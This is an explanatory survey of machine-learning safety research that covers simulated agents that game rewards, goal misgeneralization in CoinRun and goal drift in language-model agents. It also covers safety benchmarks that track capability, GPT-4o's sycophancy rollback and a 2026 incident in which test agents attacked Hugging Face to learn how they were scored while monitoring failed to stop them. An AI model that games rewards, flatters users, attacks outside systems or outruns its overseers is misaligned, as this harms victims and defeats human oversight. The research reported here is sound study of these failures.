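CVaR can also help when the reward is uncertain. Ma and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Daniel Brown, later an organiser of the Control workshop, and others that applies it to rewards learned from human preferences. The robot in the earlier example can hide dirt, which earns 10 or 0 depending on which reward function is right, or vacuum, which earns 8 either way. If the robot is 90% sure of the function that gives 10 for hiding dirt, hiding dirt has the higher average reward, 9 against 8. But in the worst 10% of cases hiding dirt earns 0 and vacuuming earns 8, so a sufficiently cautious robot vacuums.

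## Experiments with simulated agents

The proofs about safe decisions hold only if the reward, the costs and the model of the environment are correct. In a simulator, researchers can make one of these wrong on purpose and watch what a trained agent does. They know which outcome they want because they wrote the environment, and the agent's failures harm nobody.

### Unseen levels and rare failures

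Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of small worlds and tested them on new ones. Each world was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on lava, and 0 if the run ended at the fifty-step limit. In the harder version, the agent saw only part of the map and uncovered the rest as it moved. The team treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping on lava as a catastrophe.

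The basic agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In the SafeML 2019 version of their paper, Kenton and colleagues found that these agents still stepped on lava in some new worlds, even after performing near-perfectly in 1,000 training worlds.

Two additions reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them. One was an ensemble that averaged the estimates of nine networks, so a single network's wrongly high estimate for a step onto lava had little effect. The other was a blocker, a classifier that had learned from the catastrophes in training. It stopped any action that looked too dangerous, and the agent then tried its next-best action. With more than 100 training worlds, agents with a blocker solved fewer new worlds than agents without one, possibly because the blocker stopped too many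 safe actions.

Kenton and colleagues tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin on the right. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Neither averaging the five agents' outputs nor taking a majority vote significantly reduced the number of falls. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change course in the air, so the dangerous decision comes well before the fall. The research group suggested on its blog (OATML, 2019) that an ensemble can also make an agent's actions inconsistent from one step to the next.

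The reward may have contributed too. In CoinRun, the agent received a reward of −5 for either falling into lava or running out of time, whereas in the grid worlds only lava carried a penalty. The CoinRun agents therefore had little reason to learn the difference between the two outcomes, even though the evaluation treated them very differently.

The ensemble was more useful as a warning system. Kenton and colleagues calculated

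U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. Five estimates of 2 have the same average as estimates of −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, but only the second set shows disagreement. On 1,000 new levels, including σ made it easier to predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with more training levels or a ten-step window. This limits its practical value, because an agent one step from the lava is usually already in the air, where nobody can save it.

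All these test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, so they would rarely include an unusually hard one. In another SafeML paper, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for hard levels directly. Their agents moved through three-dimensional mazes, a task on which such agents had recently matched the average human score. The team used an optimiser to change the layout until the agent did as badly as possible. The agents failed to find the goal even in some surprisingly simple mazes, and other agents with very different networks failed in the same mazes.

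Random testing can easily miss such cases. If an agent fails in one maze in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random mazes has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues warned in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing can severely underestimate the probability of failure. Searching for the worst maze does not show how often that maze would come up in use, so they treated finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems.

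### Constraints and side effects

In November 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released OpenAI's Safety Gym, which tested constrained decision processes with simulated robots. A point-like robot, a car and a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards or fragile objects. The limit on unsafe contact was an average of 25 steps per 1,000-step run.

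Agents that ignored the costs earned the most reward but went far over the limit. Agents that used a Lagrange multiplier stayed close to the limit but earned much less. Constrained policy optimisation is designed to nearly satisfy the constraint after every update, but it was worse at keeping to the limit than the simpler multiplier. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in its approximations. A robot that meets the limit can still spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact.

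Safety Gym's designers listed the hazards in advance. SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI published in December 2019, tested for damage that the reward does not account for. Its world follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. It may destroy other patterns on the way, and the damage can keep spreading after the agent has left.

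Wainwright and Eckersley compared the final state of the world with the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. If they had compared it with the starting state, they would have blamed the agent for changes that were going to happen anyway. Agents trained only on reward completed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

SafeLife covered a topic that seems to have been missing from SafeML's accepted papers. It may have appeared at the Decision workshop that month. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues listed Wainwright among the poster presenters there but gave no titles, so his poster may have been on other work.

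### Rewards that agents can game

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studied agents whose reward only approximates what the designer wants. Quantilization means choosing at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. In Carey's version, the agent ranks human demonstrations by their reward and imitates only the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates all of them, and as q approaches 0 it imitates only the highest-scoring one.

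Suppose people have recorded 100 runs with the cleaning robot, and the robot hides dirt only in the two highest-scoring runs. A robot that maximises its score will always hide dirt. One that imitates a random run from the top ten will do so 20% of the time, and one that imitates a random run from all 100 will do so 2% of the time. In general, a quantilizer takes an action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did.

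This gives a guarantee if the score can overstate the true value of a run but never understate it:

expected true reward ≥ expected score − k/q

Here k is the average amount by which the score overstates the value of the demonstrations. If hiding dirt overstates the value by 50, then k = 0.02 × 50 = 1. With q = 0.1, the score overstates the robot's true performance by at most 10 on average, and the overstatement reaches that limit when the robot hides dirt on 20% of runs. With q = 0.01, the limit rises to 100 and the guarantee is useless.

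Carey changed the reward in three standard environments so that agents could game it.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Reward the agent received | Intended task | What the reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
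| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the reward maximisers in all three environments. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Krakovna wrote in her workshop report that quantilization beat both alternatives in every environment, and Carey's abstract is similarly positive, but his detailed results do not support these claims.

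The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, but the clearest success was in Hopper. The amount of data may explain this, since the top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball. The method also depends on honest demonstrators. A commenter on *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that all the demonstrators exploit the metric as far as they can. In that case k would be large, and imitating the best-scoring runs would make matters worse.

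David Krueger and colleagues studied a different way to game a task, in which the agent changes the inputs it will receive later. Their SafeML paper was about meta-learning, where an outer program adjusts or selects the learning programs that do the task. In the coffee example, a robot trained only on the accuracy of its current prediction gains nothing from making tomorrow's prediction easier. But an outer program that compares several robots over a month and keeps the most accurate will favour one that wakes its owner early each morning, even if nobody rewards this behaviour directly.

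Krakovna reports that Krueger and colleagues produced the behaviour in experiments and showed how to avoid it. In a 2020 version of the work, they found that ordinary Q-learning could also behave this way. To prevent it, they moved learners between environments during training, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made.

### Objective robustness at UDL 2021

In these experiments, the agent did well on a reward that was wrong or incomplete. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead whether an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They defined an objective robustness failure as one in which an agent trained on a reward R still acts competently in a new setting but gets a low reward because it seems to pursue some other objective R′. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently.

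For example, suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of rubbish it collects, and trains in homes where all the rubbish is in the kitchen. In a new home with rubbish in the bedroom, it might get stuck at the bedroom door, which would be a capability failure. Or it might drive skilfully past the bedroom to a kitchen with no rubbish in it. The reward was right in both homes, but in training, "go to the kitchen" and "go to the rubbish" led to the same behaviour.

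Koch and colleagues tested this in four versions of games from Procgen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. They usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so that it could not succeed by memorising a few levels.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin at a random position | Ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin |
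| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random position | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with gems | Yellow gem | Yellow star and red gem | Went to the yellow star |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting every key was a good strategy while keys were scarce, but it wasted time when there were more than the agent needed. The agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. The maze with gems is a less convincing example of failure, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

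The same criticism applies to some extent to CoinRun. The coin was always at the right end in training, so the reward did not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the right end. Koch and colleagues agreed that it might seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick the coin, but argued that this ambiguity was the problem. Designers of real systems also have one goal in mind and cannot ensure that training rules out every other goal. Koch and colleagues expected agents to be more likely to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the real one, easier to predict or more often satisfied. For example, keys gave the agent more frequent successes than chests.

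The researchers also varied how often the coin appeared at a random position in training, from 0% to 10% of the time. The agent ignored the coin less often as this share rose, and a share of 2% cut such failures to about a third. This is good evidence that the fixed position caused the problem, because the researchers changed nothing else.

They argued that these failures should be treated as a separate problem because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do unlimited harm, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. CoinRun does not test this claim, since an agent that misses a coin does no harm. Accidents can also be very serious. Their own example of a capability failure was a self-driving car that fails to brake. The distinction is more useful for deciding how to fix a system. More driving practice might get the cleaning robot through the bedroom door, but it would not stop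 the robot from driving past the rubbish.

### From a robustness paper to goal misgeneralization

The idea came from alignment research. Koch and colleagues took the term "objective robustness" from Evan Hubinger, whose work with others on learned optimisation was their main inspiration. Hubinger and his colleagues had studied what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective that differs from the one used in training. AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to safety research, brought Koch's team together and, with Open Philanthropy, funded their work.

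Yet the paper also suited a robustness workshop. Koch and colleagues described the failure as a type of out-of-distribution robustness problem, like that of a classifier that recognises cows on Alpine pastures but not on a beach. In the call published by ICML, the organisers of UDL 2021 had asked for learning algorithms that generalise better outside the training distribution, and an agent that ignores a coin in a new place fails to generalise in this way. On the workshop's page, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey emphasised how the risks from such failures differed from those that robustness researchers usually considered.

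Alignment researchers could therefore reach a different audience by describing their work as robustness research, but the paper was not a focus of the workshop. It was presented as a poster rather than as one of the six contributed talks. Only one of those talks was about reinforcement learning, and it covered detecting changes in how an environment behaves, which is closer to UDL's usual subject. The programme does not show how many participants read the poster or what they thought of it.

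The work appeared at ICML's main conference a year later as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues kept the distinction between the two kinds of failure. They adopted the new term from Rohin Shah to avoid confusion with a badly specified reward and to keep to one name for the phenomenon. The new term emphasised the goal, but they still described the problem as a failure to generalise out of distribution. Krueger joined as an author after the first version, and Dan Hendrycks, one of the UDL organisers, gave feedback on drafts.

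The later version also examined what the CoinRun agent had learned. It had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it.

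The first description of the agent's goal, "reach the far right end of the level", was therefore not quite right. "Keep moving right" predicted the actor's behaviour better, and neither phrase described the critic. Koch and colleagues had defined a goal by whether it helps predict what a system does, without assuming the system represents it internally. Under this definition, a new test can always show that the supposed goal was wrong.

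Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, ran a more formal test in a grid world. He calculated how well two explanations accounted for an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules. The probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 both for a path to the right goal and for a competent path to the wrong one, but only 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. The method separated the two kinds of failure as intended, but the researchers acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

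Shah and others later repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and confirmed that an agent trained with the coin at the right end of the level typically ignored it elsewhere. When the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that avoided the failure even though the coin was always on the right in its original training. But it kept learning in the test levels, without reward, and could therefore learn that the coin was no longer at the end of the level. Koch and colleagues' agent had no such opportunity. The method is therefore useful when a system can gather experience before it has to act safely, but less so when its first mistake is serious.

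### Language-model agents

The same kind of failure is harder to identify in agents built from language models. A language-model agent gets its goal partly from training and partly from written instructions, and its training data may include similar tasks. If a coding agent alters a test so that its program passes, the developer may have rewarded it for passing tests, which is a specification failure. Or the reward may have been right, but the agent learned a substitute goal that usually earned it. An outsider who sees only the altered test cannot tell which happened.

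In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem that can be tested without access to the training data. They gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from the preceding text. As in the CoinRun failure, the agents could still act but moved away from the assigned goal. The cause may be different, because the change happened during a single long task and not between training and use.

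CoinRun shows that an agent trained with a correct reward can behave competently and still pursue the wrong goal. It does not show how often this happens in larger systems. A language model trains on far more varied data, which may break many accidental connections like the one between the coin and the right-hand end of the level. But more complex tasks also contain more substitute goals, as Koch and colleagues pointed out. The failure could therefore become rarer or more common.

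The remedy is also harder to generalize than the example. Moving the coin in a small share of levels worked because the researchers already knew that its position was the problem. A developer who does not know which feature of the training data an agent relies on cannot deliberately vary it, and collecting more data of the same kind would not break the link between that feature and the reward.

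## Later tests of whether these measures track safety

Researchers at the workshops mostly judged progress by scores, such as calibration error or accuracy under attack. A better score could reflect progress on a safety problem, or only that newer models were better in general. "Accuracy on the Line" had already raised this doubt about shifted data, where a model's accuracy often rose with its accuracy on ordinary test data.

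### The capability component

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the problem across dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They used the term to mean presenting a general improvement as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, one of the UDL organisers, contributed the idea for the paper, which appeared in the NeurIPS track on datasets and benchmarks.

The method has three steps. The team first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that spreads the models out most:

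capability score of model i = Σ_j w_j z_ij

Here z_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variance in the scores. It ranged from −7.56 for the weakest chat model to 4.85 for the strongest. For image classifiers, the team used ImageNet accuracy instead.

The last step compares the capability score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The Spearman correlation does this by rank. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

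ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives invented scores for five models.

| Model | Capability score | Accuracy on hard photographs | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 41% | 60% |
| B | −1 | 58% | 74% |
| C | 0 | 52% | 35% |
| D | 2 | 70% | 66% |
| E | 5 | 83% | 48% |

On the photographs, only B and C are out of order, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. On the attacks, Σd² = 26 and ρ = −0.3. A company that replaced model A with model E would double its score on the photographs without doing any safety research, but model E would resist fewer attacks.

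Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capability is about as closely related to it as one capability test is to another.

### Correlations for calibration, attacks and other measures

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table shows a selection, including the two measures closest to the work at UDL and SafeML. Calibration is compared with accuracy on the same data, not with the capability score.

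| Measure | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: Brier score | Language / image | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Calibration: RMS error | Language / image | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | Image | 0.98 |
| PGD attack on ImageNet | Image | −0.42 |
| ANLI: text problems that people wrote to fool older models | Language | 0.82 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Language | −0.28 to −0.43 |
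| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions, multiple choice | Language | 0.81 |
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | Language | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy: not just repeating the user's view | Language | −0.67 |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Language | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The two calibration results differ because the Brier score combines two things. In a simplified form that looks only at whether the chosen answer is right, it is

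Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

where c is the model's confidence and a(c) is the share of answers with that confidence that are right. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second depends on accuracy and gets smaller as a(c) approaches 1.

The Brier score and RMS calibration error can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.6, while another is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8. The first is perfectly calibrated, so its RMS calibration error is 0, compared with 0.15 for the second. But the second has the better (lower) Brier score, at 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, compared with 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the first.

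This does not undermine the main UDL findings on calibration. Ovadia and colleagues reported expected calibration error as well as the Brier score, and they compared methods on the same type of network, a setting where Ren and colleagues thought the Brier score might work well. The low figure for RMS error suggests that improving accuracy will not automatically improve calibration. Training for chat made calibration worse, raising the RMS error of language models by 11.5% on average.

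For adversarial robustness, Ren and colleagues distinguished static tests, which reuse a fixed set of difficult examples, from dynamic attacks. They thought that static tests such as ImageNet-A might once have measured something distinct but had become almost indistinguishable from general performance. Robustness to the PGD attack, the norm-ball problem from the period's papers on adversarial examples, was negatively correlated with general performance.

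Most of the classifiers in the PGD test were versions of four network designs, trained against attacks of different strengths. The negative correlation may therefore mostly reflect the ordinary accuracy lost through adversarial training, rather than the effect of building larger models. The distinction between static and dynamic is also less clear for language models, because the jailbreaks were transferred from elsewhere rather than designed for each model.

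Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection, which includes detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because they saw no well-established benchmarks for it. Their results therefore don't cover a fifth of the 2021 UDL posters.

### Whether correlated problems solve themselves

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for other safety researchers, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that the field should spend its limited time and computing power on problems that greater capability does not affect or makes worse. They expected companies to keep making models more capable for commercial reasons, which would raise any safety score highly correlated with capability whether or not safety researchers worked on it. By this argument, work on jailbreaks or RMS calibration error is a better use of safety funding than work on ImageNet-A.

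The argument holds only if the benchmark measures the problem properly. As adamk and colleagues acknowledged, a high correlation can also mean that the test misses cases in which a more capable system is not safer. For example, a cleaning robot that gets better at recognising rubbish in a test may also get better at hiding rubbish.

A problem that shrinks as models become more capable can still matter in the meantime. If better models reduce a hospital's error rate on unfamiliar scans from 20% to 10%, 10% may still be too high, and a hospital that can only afford a small model may not get the improvement. A rank correlation does not show how large the improvement is. In a comment on the post, nostalgebraist argued that a score is useful for safetywashing only if it rises a lot with capability, and adamk agreed that the variation in scores between models mattered too. The post also exempts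 diagnostic benchmarks, which people use to find out whether a model has reached some threshold, because nobody is trying to raise those scores.

Another reader, shash42, questioned whether the correlations describe the benchmarks themselves. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them, so the correlations could reflect companies' choices instead. For example, if companies started to remove weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the test. In reply, adamk agreed that correlations do not show cause and said the team did not claim they would persist in more capable models. The correlation for TruthfulQA, for instance, had been lower among weaker models.

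These replies weaken the prediction more than they weaken the warning. A developer who reports a higher ImageNet-A score as a safety achievement still has to show that the model did not simply become more accurate overall.

### Re-tests on newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20.

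Small samples were part of the problem. A trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which makes such chance correlations less likely but does not rule them out.

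The choice of metric mattered as much for R-Judge as it had for calibration. On the same 20 models, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge. Its headline metric, F1, was an even worse measure of judgement, because labelling every record "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

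Wang and colleagues also nearly re-tested one of the earlier results. They found that resistance to jailbreaks correlated with capability at 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across an expanded set of 41, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations. The two teams used different prompts, and Wang and colleagues called all their analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. Still, the pattern in 2024, when more capable models seemed slightly less resistant, may since have begun to reverse. This could be because developers trained their better models to resist jailbreaks, which is the kind of change shash42 had in mind.

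The closest work to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a broader study that ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on the same safety concept, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when the team separately analysed models from before and after October 2024, so the general pattern seems more stable than any single correlation.

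A safety test can measure reasoning. For example, in one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias.

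Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored affects the correlations. Whether another language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks agreed than whether they were about the same concept. This could explain part of the earlier results, since TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with capability as a multiple-choice test but only 0.33 when chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored them for truth alone. The correlation was 0.73 when the score also counted whether an answer was informative. Format cannot explain everything, though, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions, which are also multiple choice.

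Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether safety is a single underlying quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they fitted statistical models to 192 language models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a change that improves a model's score on one safety benchmark can lower its score on another. There is therefore no single answer to whether "safety" rises with capability.

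Other results depend on what the researcher holds constant. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between attack success rate and general accuracy. Subtracting each model's and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03, so general ability in a language did not explain why attacks worked better in some combinations of model and language than in others. But this subtraction also removes the differences between strong and weak models, which Ren and colleagues had measured, so the two results are compatible. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, likewise found that how much a test suite mixed capability with safety depended heavily on how it was built.

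None of these newer experiments measured calibration or robustness to small image changes. Ren and colleagues' figures for both come from models released by 2024, so they are not current.

### Recent failures and the 2019 categories

Benchmarks also cover only a narrow sample of how people use these systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 143 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed, or 68%, rely on single exchanges with a model. Real failures can involve many steps and several causes, as SafeML's categories of specification, robustness and assurance help to show.

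In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. This was a specification failure, since the model did well on a score that only approximated what OpenAI wanted. It was also an assurance failure, because OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy. Ren and colleagues had found a year earlier that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, and in this case the negative correlation between capability and safety pointed to a problem that lasted.

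Robustness failures are easiest to see in tests of agents that read outside material, such as emails or web pages, where an attacker can plant instructions. Wang and colleagues found that 18 released models resisted between 31% and 94% of planted instructions, depending on the model, counting only valid outputs. These planted instructions are adversarial examples in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues recommended.

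The most serious case was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

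That motive suggests a specification failure, similar to the simulated agents that gamed their rewards in 2019 but with a real victim. Assurance failed too, because the attack lasted several days and OpenAI's monitoring and control didn't stop it in time. It is harder to say whether robustness also failed because, as with a coding agent that alters a test, outsiders need evidence about training to tell a faulty reward from a wrongly learned goal. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models and search the training data for similar incidents.

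The most common measures from this period would not have given warning of such an attack. An agent can be well calibrated and hard to fool with altered inputs, and still try to find out how to get a better score. SafeML covered reward hacking and monitoring, which were more relevant, but the workshops did not produce a standard measure for either.

The evidence from incidents is limited. METR reported that OpenAI could redact non-public information but that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The data lacked a small part of the relevant activity and included so much of the rest that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,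 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

Companies also report only the failures they notice and choose to disclose, and nobody outside them knows how many similar tests or releases went well. A count of incidents by category therefore could not show whether specification failures are more common than robustness failures, or whether either is becoming rarer.

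Unlike the image classifiers and simulated agents of 2019, the agents of 2026 write programs, use other software and work for days. Their failures show that the older measures are incomplete for them, but a hospital that uses an image classifier still needs to know how well it is calibrated and whether it will work with a new scanner.

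## Arguments over whether the framing helped or narrowed safety research

Some workshop organisers put image classifiers, simulated agents and long-term risks under one heading because they expected researchers in these areas to learn from each other. Participants and critics disagreed about whether this worked. Most of what they wrote records what people intended or believed. There is much less evidence that the workshops led researchers to choose different problems or collaborators.

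### A shared vocabulary

SafeML 2019 held panels on overlaps between research areas and on priorities. Krakovna reported that the main conclusion about overlaps was that better interpretability helps with every safety problem. The Future of Life Institute had given examples of this in its report on NIPS 2017. A researcher could test whether an agent is indifferent to being switched off by looking for a part of its network that represents the off switch and checking whether the agent uses that part in its decisions. Finding parts that represent states such as "broken" or "stuck" could help with side effects. But researchers mostly examined networks by visualizing what the networks had learned, and concepts like these are hard to visualize.

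Cynthia Rudin also argued in her SafeML talk that interpretability helps in all areas of safety and does not have to make models less accurate. Krakovna gave no example of a method that had already helped with both near-term and long-term problems.

The panel warned that some near-term solutions may be too specific to help with value alignment, even where the problems look alike. A list of forbidden actions, for example, may be enough for a simple household robot but not for an agent that can think of harmful actions nobody has listed.

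The panel's priorities included complex environments for testing value alignment, such as a Minecraft task in which an agent has to build something without touching existing structures. It also wanted better cybersecurity, and definitions of fairness with more input from social scientists. SafeLife, which appeared seven months later, set agents a task much like the Minecraft one. The panel could have influenced its design, but researchers had been listing side effects as a problem since 2016, so its designers may well have had the idea on their own.

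A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreements, because two people can both support "safety" but want entirely different research. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch accepted that the phrase "AI safety" might help to build a coalition, since it covers both self-driving cars and superintelligent systems. But he objected to using it as a synonym for "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

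There is little sign that the two communities merged. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem at some distance from academia. Some individuals did move between the groups. David Krueger, for example, presented at SafeML and later became a co-author of the goal misgeneralization paper, which had started as a UDL poster. But he was already working on alignment before SafeML, as a co-organiser of the 2017 workshop, so his career is not evidence that SafeML led anyone to move from one group to the other.

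### Robustness as a step towards alignment

The SafeML panel also thought that research on adversarial examples could contribute to value alignment, because an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function. Goodfellow (2017) made this argument in his talk at the 2017 alignment workshop, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. He claimed that guaranteeing safety through alignment probably requires solving adversarial robustness first.

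The claim depended on a condition that Goodfellow had doubts about. He argued that people have different values, that some people have bad ones, and that people can cooperate without being fully aligned. He also thought alignment might be harder to achieve than safety based on a simple principle, such as keeping an agent's impact low or its actions reversible.

He defined alignment broadly as learning and respecting human preferences. By that definition, an image classifier is a model of preferences, since it has learned how people prefer to label pictures. Someone who adjusts an image to maximise the classifier's score for "airplane" can end up with a picture that looks nothing like an airplane. An agent that maximises a learned reward similarly searches for whatever the reward model scores highly.

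Searching for the highest-scoring answer can turn a reward model's rare errors into frequent ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is faulty, and the reward model gives those answers its highest scores but judges the rest sensibly. If the chatbot gives the first answer it generates, that answer will be faulty 0.1% of the time. If it generates 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, its answer will be faulty 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

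Goodfellow considered a gentler alternative, in which the system produces something like what people have approved of before instead of maximising their approval. This was also difficult. For example, one image generator had learned to add floating symbols to its pictures of cats, presumably because many of its training photographs had captions.

Researchers later tested the central step of the argument on language models. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model to score well with one of the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the large model's score roughly followed

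R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to 0 when d = 4. Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe.

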